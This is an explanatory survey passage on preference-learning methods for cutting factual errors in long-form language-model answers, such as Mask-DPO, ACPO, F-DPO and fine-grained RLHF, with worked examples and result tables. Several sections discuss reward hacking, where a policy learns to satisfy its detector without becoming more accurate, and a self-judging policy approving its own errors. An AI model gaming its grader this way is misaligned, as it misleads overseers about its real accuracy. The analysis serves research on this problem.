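An untrained model was overconfident in its own claims, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to grade better. They took 82,362 questions from Wikipedia and from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests for language models. The model answered each question 30 times, and a program marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The model then learned to label the correct answers "True" and the others "False". The method uses outside evidence because the grader learned from about 2.5 million of these marked examples, although nobody looked up the claims in the biographies.

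That training accounts for most of the benefit:

| Llama-2-7B, biographies | Correct | Incorrect | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune's confidence score | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Self-grading, untrained grader | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Self-grading, trained grader | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

Precision rose by six points with the trained grader, but each biography contained nearly two more errors than before. The biographies were longer, with 37% more correct facts and 14% more errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reader cares more about the number of false statements or their share.

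FactTune did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in Tian and colleagues' own. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they used 50 training prompts instead of about 300. The people in their test set came from FActScore's, which includes many obscure subjects, and this may explain why precision was so low even before fine-tuning.

### Rewarding agreement between answers

Claim extraction and resampling require many model calls. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) estimates that FactTune would need two million calls to GPT-3.5 to process the LongFact prompts. The paper's method, ACPO, compares the sampled answers with each other and needs no calls to a stronger model.

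For each prompt, the model writes 30 answers. ACPO splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as one fact. A small model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences whose numbers are close. A sentence earns +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone. An answer's score is the sum over its sentences. An answer with six matched sentences and four unmatched ones scores 2, while one with five matched and one unmatched scores 4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the prompt's only preference pair, so the 2,097 training prompts yield 2,097 pairs.

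An example about the diamond company De Beers shows why this can work. The answer ACPO rejected describes a rival firm called Cut Stone, which never existed. A model that makes up a company in one answer is unlikely to make up the same one in another, so the sentence loses a point because no other answer supports it.

Scoring the answers to one prompt with ACPO took 3.3 seconds, while checking them with GPT-4 took 15 to 23 minutes. But ACPO's comparison is coarse. It may count two sentences as agreeing when they give different years for the same event, because their numbers can be nearly the same.

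Chen and colleagues compared ACPO with FactAlign, a 2024 method that trains on FActScore's verdicts and so does use Wikipedia:

| Model and test | Precision before | FactAlign | ACPO | Claims before | Claims after ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 121 | 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 61 | 68 |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% | 81.2% | 84.6% | 90 | 71 |
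| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 88 | 67 |

ACPO had higher precision in three of the four tests, and its average across all four was 1.95 points higher. The two models improved in different ways, judging by rough counts from multiplying average precision by the average number of claims. Phi-3-mini went from about 20 unsupported claims per LongFact answer to 11, but also lost about 10 supported ones. Llama-3-8B gained about 21 supported claims, while its unsupported claims rose from about 24 to 26. The researchers attribute the difference to Phi-3-mini's less consistent sampling. About three quarters of its groups contained a single sentence, so its short answers tended to avoid penalties and be preferred.

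Length alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers always preferred the shortest biography, Phi-3-mini's answers shrank to 11 claims with a precision of 43%, about the same as before training. Always preferring the longest gave a precision of 41%. Removing the penalty for unmatched sentences reduced ACPO's precision from 52% to 47% and raised the number of claims to 100.

### Misconceptions that a model always repeats

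ACPO and FactTune's confidence score both assume that statements a model makes consistently are more likely to be true. This is reasonable when the model's errors are guesses. For example, wrong birth years vary from answer to answer, while the correct year recurs. But a model can also learn a false statement from its training data and repeat it just as consistently.

Take two answers about the Great Wall of China that share four claims, each with a confidence of 0.90. The first adds that people can see the wall from the Moon, which is a myth. The second adds instead that the wall is about 21,000 km long, the total from an official Chinese survey. Suppose the model has learned the myth thoroughly but has read several different lengths, which depend on the sections that people count (the numbers are invented):

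| Added claim | True? | The model's 20 answers | Confidence | Score of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from the Moon | No | "The Moon" 20 times | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| About 21,000 km long | Yes | 21,000 km 9 times, other lengths 11 times | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The answer containing the myth is labeled as preferred, so DPO makes it more probable. Taking 200 samples instead of 20 would give the same result. ACPO would also reward the myth because the other answers repeat it, and a model that has learned the myth as fact will grade it "True", so reversing the label requires outside evidence.

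Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct test with their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular belief. They gave the untrained grader a correct answer and a random wrong one, and recorded how often it assigned the correct one the higher probability. It did so 80% of the time on everyday common-sense questions but only 51% of the time on TruthfulQA, which is no better than chance. Training the grader raised the TruthfulQA figure only to 59%.

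They also trained Llama-2-7B to prefer whichever answer was most common among its own samples. The share of TruthfulQA questions it answered both truthfully and informatively rose only from 39% to 42%, compared with 53% when using the trained grader. The share it answered truthfully, whether or not informatively, fell from 50% to 44%, because the model now rarely gave replies such as "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. Even with the trained grader, the model repeated the superstition that a black cat brings bad luck.

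A second round of ACPO also suggests that answers can become more consistent with each other without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the tuned Phi-3-mini and repeated the procedure. The average consistency score on biographies rose from 1.3 to 2.3, but factual precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the training prompts. A developer choosing between the two models by consistency score alone would have picked the less accurate one.

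### How often a noisy verifier reverses a pair

Outside evidence has its own weakness, which is that the verifier makes mistakes. Take again two answers with 16 and 14 true claims out of 20 (precisions of 0.80 and 0.70), this time with a verifier that is wrong on 10% of claims, independently, whether they are true or false. The average number of claims it accepts is

$$16 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1 = 14.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 14 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.1 = 13.2 .$$

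If the verifier judges each claim correctly 90% of the time, the better answer's expected lead shrinks from 2 claims to 1.6. Each verdict has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so over 40 claims the lead has a variance of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.9. The worse answer scores higher when chance lowers the lead by more than $1.6 / 1.9 = 0.84$ standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, this gives about 20% of pairs the wrong label.

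The normal approximation treats the number of accepted claims as continuous, which in effect counts half the ties as correctly ordered pairs and half as reversed. An exact calculation gives about 13% reversed pairs and 14% ties. FactTune drops the ties, and about 15% of the remaining pairs would be reversed.

In general, if the answers have $n$ claims each and differ by $k$ true claims, and the verifier's error rate is $e$, then

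$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{k\,(1-2e)}{\sqrt{2n\,e\,(1-e)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below uses an error rate of 16%, which is close to what human audits found for MiniCheck, GPT-4o and VeriScore.

| Difference in true claims, out of 20 | Wrong order, 10% error rate | Wrong order, 16% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 38% |
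| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 4% |

Most of the damage comes from pairs of similar quality, and a method that uses every pair includes many of those. Choosing only the best and worst of 30 answers avoids them, at the cost of having fewer pairs. Chen and colleagues' results mostly favour the wider gap, although their scores measured consistency and not support in documents. When they drew on the five best and five worst answers instead, precision fell in three of their four tests, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and rose by 0.5 in the fourth. (They also tried adjusting the pairs for length, a remedy that belongs with the later discussion of short answers.)

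Random reversals weaken DPO without turning it around. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which grows as the policy favours the preferred answer. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels on similar pairs is reversed, the average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. With clean labels the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows. With one label in five reversed, it is lowest at $m = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$, where the policy still favours the better answer but less strongly. More pairs help the policy find that point.

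Systematic errors, such as rejecting true claims about obscure people, are worse, because more pairs only teach the policy the mistake more thoroughly.

### Combining several imperfect metrics

One way to remove doubtful labels is to score each pair with two metrics and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested this on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Their metrics measure faithfulness to the source text, so the results may not apply to questions that a model answers from memory.

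The first metric compares the summary's sentences with the source's by meaning. The second uses a model to check whether the source implies the summary. The scores are on different scales, so the researchers converted each metric's scores into a vote for one summary in each pair. They removed the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed. They also paired summaries that were nearly alike, such as the summarization model's two most probable outputs, so that the two would differ more in facts than in style.

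A third metric, AlignScore, which played no part in the training, measured the results. These are the scores for pairs made from the two most probable summaries:

| Model and data | Before | Similarity only | Implication only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2, news | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
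| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), Reddit | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

Training on a single metric lowered AlignScore in 13 of 32 cases across the models, datasets and ways of making pairs that Ye and colleagues tried, while training on both metrics never lowered it. The benefit of the filter is less certain, since it raised the score in 11 of 16 cases but lowered it in the other 5, perhaps because it also removed useful pairs. The gains were large for BART, an older and smaller model, and mostly a few points or less for the newer ones.

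In most settings, ChatGPT judged the summaries from the models without this training to be better overall, often because they contained more detail.

Requiring two metrics to agree helps more when they make different mistakes. If each metric independently picks the wrong summary 20% of the time, they agree on the right one in 64% of pairs and on the wrong one in 4%. They disagree on the remaining 32%, within the range Ye and colleagues observed. Only 6% of the labels that pass the filter are then wrong. More wrong labels pass the filter if the metrics tend to fail on the same pairs.

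Shared mistakes are a greater danger in long-form question answering than in summarisation, where both metrics use the complete source document. In question answering, two verifiers may check a claim about an obscure person against the same search results. If the relevant page is missing, both will reject the claim even if it is true, and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

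## Using error labels inside the training loss

Because DPO gives a whole answer one label, it also raises the false sentences of the preferred answer and lowers the true sentences of the rejected one. Better scoring can't remove this flaw. Take two invented answers about the Great Fire of London. The last column gives $d_\theta$ for each sentence, the change in its log-probability since training began:

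| Answer | Sentence | True? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | It broke out in September 1666 in a bakery on Pudding Lane | Yes | +1.0 |
| Preferred | It destroyed the old St Paul's Cathedral | Yes | +0.5 |
| Preferred | Inigo Jones designed the new cathedral | No | +0.5 |
| Rejected | It burned for about four days | Yes | −1.0 |
| Rejected | It began in Westminster | No | −1.5 |
| Rejected | It killed half of the city's people | No | −0.5 |

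The label is right, since the preferred answer has two true sentences and the other has one. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its sentences' log-probabilities, so the differences for the two answers are +2 and −3. These match the earlier DPO example, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss again falls from 0.693 to 0.474. But 30% of the gap of 5 between the answers comes from changes that make the model less accurate: 0.5 from the false sentence about Inigo Jones becoming more likely, and 1.0 from the true sentence about the four days becoming less likely.

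### Masking the misleading sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, drop those two sentences from the loss. Several of them had built ANAH-v2, the sentence-level detector, and they use it to label each sentence $s_i$ of both answers with $a_i = 0$ if it is correct and $a_i = 1$ if it is wrong. The loss then uses only some of the sentences:

$$\mathcal{M}_w = \sum_{i \in y_w} \mathbb{1}[a_i = 0]\, d_\theta(s_i), \qquad \mathcal{M}_l = \sum_{j \in y_l} \mathbb{1}[a_j = 1]\, d_\theta(s_j),$$

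$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \mathcal{M}_w - \beta \mathcal{M}_l\big)\Big].$$

In the example, $\mathcal{M}_w = 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and $\mathcal{M}_l = -1.5 - 0.5 = -2.0$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.35 and the loss is 0.533. This is higher than DPO's 0.474 because the loss doesn't count the two harmful changes as improvements. Four terms remain, and the next update raises the probability of the two true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers that of the two false sentences in the rejected answer.

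The mask only removes the reward for the sentence about Inigo Jones. Training penalizes the sentence only if it appears in a rejected answer.

Detector mistakes do less damage here than they do to ordinary preference pairs. If ANAH-v2 wrongly passes the Jones sentence as correct, the loss raises that sentence's probability, as DPO would have done. If it wrongly flags the sentence about Pudding Lane, the loss leaves out a useful sentence. If a few wrong labels rank the worse answer above the better one, the loss still raises the probability of only the sentences that the detector passed and lowers the probability of only those it flagged.

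Gu and colleagues built the preference pairs from 32 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated for each of 8,046 questions. For each question, they used the answer with the highest share of correct sentences as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest share as the rejected answer. They counted sentences that state no fact as correct and unverifiable sentences as wrong. They discarded a pair if the preferred answer had no correct sentences or the rejected answer had no wrong ones.

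### One model, two evaluators

The 177 test questions cover topics that don't appear in the training set. Gu and colleagues scored the answers with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, and again with FActScore:

| | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |
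| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 53.44% | 21.92% |

The gain is 28 points by the first measure and 6 by the second, for the same model on the same questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that the policy learned to write answers that ANAH-v2 marks as correct, not all of which are true.

Errors in FActScore could explain some of the gap. Its scores are suspiciously low, because splitting sentences into claims should normally raise a score (one wrong claim no longer makes the whole sentence count as wrong). It probably rejects many true claims for lack of evidence, and a noisy verifier makes real gains look smaller. But for a 28-point gain to show up as 6, FActScore would have to accept true claims only about 22 percentage points more often than false ones, assuming sentences and claims are roughly interchangeable. The audits described earlier found that verifiers distinguish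 true claims from false ones much better than that.

ANAH-v2 also seems to overstate the gain. It passed 548 sentences across the test set, up from 461, while the number of claims that FActScore supported stayed at about 5.9 per answer. By FActScore's count, the whole improvement came from leaving out unsupported claims, which fell from 21.3 to 18.6 per answer. The extra sentences may state no facts, contain errors that ANAH-v2 missed, or state facts that FActScore couldn't find in Wikipedia.

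This weakens the headline figure more than it weakens the case for the mask. The mask adds 9.1 points as measured by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 by FActScore, about a third of the total gain on both metrics. The rest comes from ordinary DPO on pairs selected using ANAH-v2.

Gu and colleagues argue that reward hacking is not a serious problem here. Their best evidence is that FactTune, which they trained on FActScore's labels, scored lower even on FActScore than unmasked DPO trained on ANAH-v2's labels. This suggests that ANAH-v2's labels carry real information about accuracy, although the margin is under one point. In discussing limitations, they call Mask-DPO's performance "somewhat exaggerated" because they used the same detector to build the training data and judge the results.

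Biographies were a new task for the tuned model, and Gu and colleagues scored them with FActScore only:

| | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

(The percentages don't equal the ratios of the counts, probably because they are averages over answers.)

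Precision rose by nine points with Mask-DPO, but the average biography contains 43% fewer claims than before and almost five fewer correct facts. If the model had dropped claims at random, about 9.5 correct and 17.9 incorrect ones would have remained. The actual figures are 12.2 and 15.2, so the model was somewhat selective, but most of the fall in errors comes from writing less. Gu and colleagues describe the result as close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which is true only of precision, since the larger model's biographies contain nearly twice as many correct facts.

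The Mask-DPO paper also tests other changes to DPO, scored by ANAH-v2. TDPO, which controls the policy's drift token by token, reached 71.0%. DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred answer's probability, reached 67.1%. SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate each token's reward, reached only 58.5%, perhaps because that model had no training on this task. Working at a finer scale doesn't help if the labels have little to do with facts. TDPO's answers contained more correct sentences than Mask-DPO's (704 against 548), but also more wrong ones (284 against 161).

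The loss would work equally well with labels for clauses or phrases, so that the true part of a partly wrong sentence would not be treated as an error. Gu and colleagues say that no available detector gave such labels. However, FAVA already marked phrases, though not very reliably.

### Rewards for segments and claims

Mask-DPO can ignore a false sentence in a good answer, but penalizing it takes a method such as reinforcement learning, where each part of an answer can earn its own reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues had already tried this, under the name fine-grained RLHF, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). In their example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model replies in one sentence that it takes longer, and in a second that the reason is the lower boiling point. The first sentence earns +0.3 for relevance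 and −0.5 for factuality. The second earns +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer as a whole earns +0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model would give the answer just one score, −0.35.

The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$th segment that $R_k$ scores. The relevance model scores pieces between commas or semicolons, the factuality model scores sentences, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The policy then learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. PPO estimates the expected reward from each point in the answer, and makes a token more likely if the reward that follows exceeds the estimate.

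Wu and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. Their T5 model wrote its answers from supplied passages, so the factuality reward measures whether an answer is faithful to those passages. Workers marked errors in about 2,800 answers. This took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers by overall quality, and workers agreed with each other more often when marking errors than when ranking.

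The error labels were also easier to learn from. The factuality model classified 78% of sentences correctly, and the completeness model ordered 71% of pairs correctly. The reward model trained on overall preferences ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

After fine-grained RLHF, the factuality model passed 81.6% of the policy's sentences, compared with 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 74.9% before either. As with Mask-DPO, the same model gave the rewards and these scores, but human annotators confirmed the ranking on 200 test questions. The annotators were more evenly split on which answer was better overall, preferring fine-grained RLHF's 61 times and ordinary RLHF's 49 times, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce this difference.

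This comparison changes two things, since fine-grained RLHF both locates errors more precisely and separates them by type. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the location of the reward. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, with one type of error and one scorer throughout. A single reward at the end of the text cut the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, and a reward after each sentence cut it to 0.081.

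The separate rewards conflict. Without the relevance reward, answers grew by about three quarters and copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences that passed fell to 64%, below the 73.5% before training, because the policy answered directly and stopped using the passages. Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter and less accurate, whereas writing less improved precision in the biographies. A model working from memory may have to guess the extra details that a model given passages can copy.

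Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, move from sentences to single claims and do without human labels. In their method, RLFH, the policy splits its own answer into sentences and then into claims. It compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative the claim is, from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim is

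$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(\text{verdict}) \times |g(\text{informativeness})|,$$

where $f$ is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones. An error about something central therefore costs more than an error about a trifle. A program matches the claim's words to the original sentence and places the reward on the token where the claim ends, which solves the problem of tracing reworded claims back to the text. Each sentence also earns a reward for informativeness that grows quickly at first and then slowly, so that the policy can't win by saying almost nothing.

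Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and varied only the place where the reward goes. The figures are average FActScores over three test sets, including biographies:

| Reward placed at | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| End of the answer | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| End of each sentence | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| End of each claim | 68.6% | 66.8% |

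This comparison is the cleanest evidence that finer labels help, because the feedback and the questions stay the same. Qwen2.5-72B, a separate and much larger model, scored the answers. The gains are modest, though, and FActScore leaves out refusals. On biographies, the Llama model answered 92% of prompts after training with sentence-level rewards and 79% after training with claim-level rewards. Part of the claim-level version's lead on biographies (55.8% against 52.0%) may come from skipping obscure people.

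Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that judges itself could also learn to approve its own errors. The retrieved passages limit this risk, and in their tests self-judging did at least as well on average as any fixed outside judge. When a fixed Qwen model judged the Llama policy, the average score was nearly as high (67.9%), but correct facts per biography fell from 17.7 to 6.8, compared with 17.3 under self-judging. For the Qwen policy, however, self-judging kept the fewest correct facts, 17.5 compared with 19.1 to 20.8 under fixed judges.

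*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes FSPO, a 2025 method that extends the idea to reasoning by rewarding factual correctness at each step instead of only in the final output.

### F-DPO and preferences that favour the false answer

F-DPO returns to one label per answer and addresses a different fault: people and models sometimes prefer the false answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital, where an annotator may choose a confident sentence about Sydney over the single word "Canberra".

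Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred answer has $h = 1$ and the rejected one has $h = 0$, F-DPO swaps them. After the swaps, $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ is 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\, \Delta h)\big)\Big], \qquad m = d_\theta(x, y_w) - d_\theta(x, y_l).$$

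The margin $\lambda$ controls how long a pair keeps affecting training. In DPO, the strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so it fades as the gap $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the gap reaches 50. With $\lambda = 100$, Chaduvula and colleagues' main setting, it is still 0.993 at that gap. Training therefore keeps pushing factual and hallucinated answers apart long after DPO's updates would have become very small. The fading also helps keep DPO near the reference model, so a large margin weakens that effect.

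F-DPO does not solve the problem of mixed answers. Both three-sentence replies about the fire contain an error, so both get $h = 1$ and $\Delta h$ is 0. The loss is then plain DPO, which means it treats the Inigo Jones claim just as plain DPO does. Most long answers contain at least one error, so this would happen often in long-form question answering.

Chaduvula and colleagues started from a general collection of preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle mistakes. The final set has 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them only the rejected answer is hallucinated. They tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the results from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. These are the hallucination rates for five of the models, on prompts held out from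 the same collection and on AlpacaEval, an outside set of 805 prompts:

| | Held out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

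On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the complaint about ordinary preference labels. F-DPO beat DPO on all seven, although Gemma-2-2B was still worse than before training. Both parts of the method contributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone cut DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone cut it to 3.2%, and both together cut it to 0.8%.

The large gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval, and Qwen3-8B gets worse there. The untuned models rarely failed on those prompts, so they had little room to improve. Still, untuned Qwen3-8B had a failure rate of 42% on the held-out prompts and 2% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the held-out prompts provoke some particular failure, and that the model learned to avoid it from similar prompts during F-DPO training.

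A further weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results without looking anything up, so the policy may have learned GPT-4o-mini's errors. Its scores correlated with human ratings on a sample ($r = 0.8$), but its factuality scores also reflected ethical judgments. When one prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, DPO's compliant answer got 1 out of 10 for factuality because it encouraged illegal acts, while F-DPO's refusal got 9.

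Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions don't depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is better evidence that F-DPO improves truthfulness, though choosing from a list is a different task from writing paragraphs.

### Pairs that differ in a single detail

Making the two answers identical except for one error also avoids the original flaw, without a mask. For example, the preferred answer could be a correct account of the fire, and the rejected answer a copy with "Christopher Wren" changed to "Inigo Jones". The tokens before the name and their contexts are the same in both answers, so their contributions to the DPO loss cancel exactly. The tokens after the name are also the same, but they follow different text, so their contributions cancel only roughly.

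Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, built 10,000 such training pairs for questions about safety regulations. Their method, DetailDPO, changes one of five things: a number, a unit, the scope of a rule, the strength of an obligation, or a condition. For example, it may change a limit of 70 megapascals to 70 bar (a tenth of the pressure), replace "shall" with "should", or delete "when pressure > 50 MPa". A program raises or lowers numbers by 10% to 20%, which keeps them plausible.

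They compared the model's answers with reference values, mostly from expert annotation, so the results don't depend on a judge that also supplied the training labels. The table shows the share of details that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong:

| | Before | Generic DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Units | 34% | 19% | 15% |
| Scope | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Obligation | 27% | 14% | 10% |
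| Conditions | 26% | 13% | 10% |
| All details | 28% | 15% | 11% |

Ordinary DPO accounts for most of the improvement, and the special pairs add four points. DetailDPO also had an advantage because it was trained on the same five kinds of error that are counted in the test. Its lead was smaller on financial filings (15% against 18%) and clinical guidelines (14% against 17%), neither of which appeared in training.

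Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the learning signal being concentrated on the changed tokens. They found that the gradient, the size of the adjustment each token produces, was 3.8 times larger at those tokens than elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for generic pairs. Their proof of this concentration is less convincing because it assumes that adjustments from several changed tokens can't cancel out. The per-token ratio of 3.8 also doesn't establish that most of the signal comes from the changed tokens, since the unchanged tokens are far more numerous and their small adjustments could add up.

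The documents the model had to read always contained the correct value, so these results concern faithfulness. The same kind of pair would be harder to use for answers from memory. A program can change Yo-Yo Ma's birth year from 1955 to 1953, but someone first has to confirm that 1955 is right, and for an obscure person that check faces the same lack of evidence as any other. The pair might also teach the model only that one date. In the regulatory task, the model can learn to copy figures exactly as the source gives them, a habit that carries over to new documents.

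## Revising answers with a detector's feedback

A developer can also give a detector's output to a second model, which rewrites the answer before anyone reads it. If the feedback on the reply about the Great Fire marks "Inigo Jones" and explains the mistake, the second model can replace the name with Wren's. Revision doesn't change the model that wrote the reply, so that model will make the same kind of mistake again. But it corrects the answer the reader gets, and it works even when the developer can't change the original model's weights.

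### Feedback about missing information

Sachdeva and colleagues built such a system, Error-Informed Refinement (EIR), from the experts' marks in HaluQuestQA. Its detector looks for missing information, which they considered the most serious fault in the answers, and not for false statements. In the reply about the fire, it could label the sentence about Inigo Jones complete and flag only the lack of detail on the damage. EIR therefore affects factual accuracy indirectly at best.

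It has three steps:

1. A feedback model reads the question and the answer, labels each sentence "complete" or "incomplete", and gives a reason for every "incomplete".
2. It does this 20 times, and a program keeps the most consistent output.
3. A refinement model receives the question, the answer and that output, and rewrites the answer.

The feedback model is LLaMA2-13B, fine-tuned on 90% of 509 annotated answers. In the answer that explained copyright through a band's songs, for example, only one of the six sentences is labeled "incomplete".

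The second step is there because the feedback model invented web references in about 20% of test cases. Experts had cited web pages in their reasons, and the model learned to add citations although it couldn't look anything up. The program first keeps the outputs that share the most common sequence of labels. It then scores each remaining reason by how often its words appear in the others:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{k=1}^{m_i} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,w_i^k \in j_s\,],$$

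where $w_i^k$ is the $k$th of the $m_i$ words in reason $i$, and $j_1, \dots, j_n$ are the sampled reasons. An invented link rarely turns up twice, so it lowers the score. This selection cut invented references to about 10% of test cases. Some probably survive because a link is a small part of a reason, and common wording elsewhere can make up for it.

The feedback model often flags the wrong sentences. It flagged exactly the sentences the expert had marked in 37.25% of test cases (19 of about 51), compared with 23.53% (12) for the same model without fine-tuning and 25.49% (13) for GPT-3.5. In another 24% of cases it flagged a neighbouring sentence, and in 39% an unrelated one. Higher consistency did not mean higher accuracy, as GPT-3.5's reasons scored 0.99 for consistency and the fine-tuned model's only 0.80.

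### Comparing the feedback with a plain request

A refinement model might improve an answer without any detector, so Sachdeva and colleagues also tried two plain prompts. "Improve" is a simple request for a better answer, and "Generic" adds a stock remark that the answer should be more complete and accurate. They then evaluated the results with TIGERScore, a 7-billion-parameter model for finding mistakes without a reference text.

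The table gives the percentage of answers with an error. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 consists of questions and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five". Under "New answer", the refinement model answered the question without seeing the original answer.

| Refinement model and questions | Original | New answer | Improve | Generic | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, HaluQuestQA | 19.61 | 15.69 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
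| LLaMA2-13B, ASQA | 34.81 | 35.02 | 20.85 | 18.67 | 16.63 |
| LLaMA2-13B, ELI5 | 22.93 | 9.61 | 10.05 | 6.06 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, HaluQuestQA | 19.61 | 17.65 | 2.61 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | 34.81 | 42.83 | 30.09 | 20.92 | 10.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 | 22.93 | 3.22 | 3.05 | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, HaluQuestQA | 19.61 | 3.92 | 1.30 | 1.96 | 4.57 |
| Mistral 7B, ASQA | 34.81 | 39.35 | 13.53 | 15.85 | 10.72 |
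| Mistral 7B, ELI5 | 22.93 | 7.91 | 3.22 | 3.81 | 3.02 |

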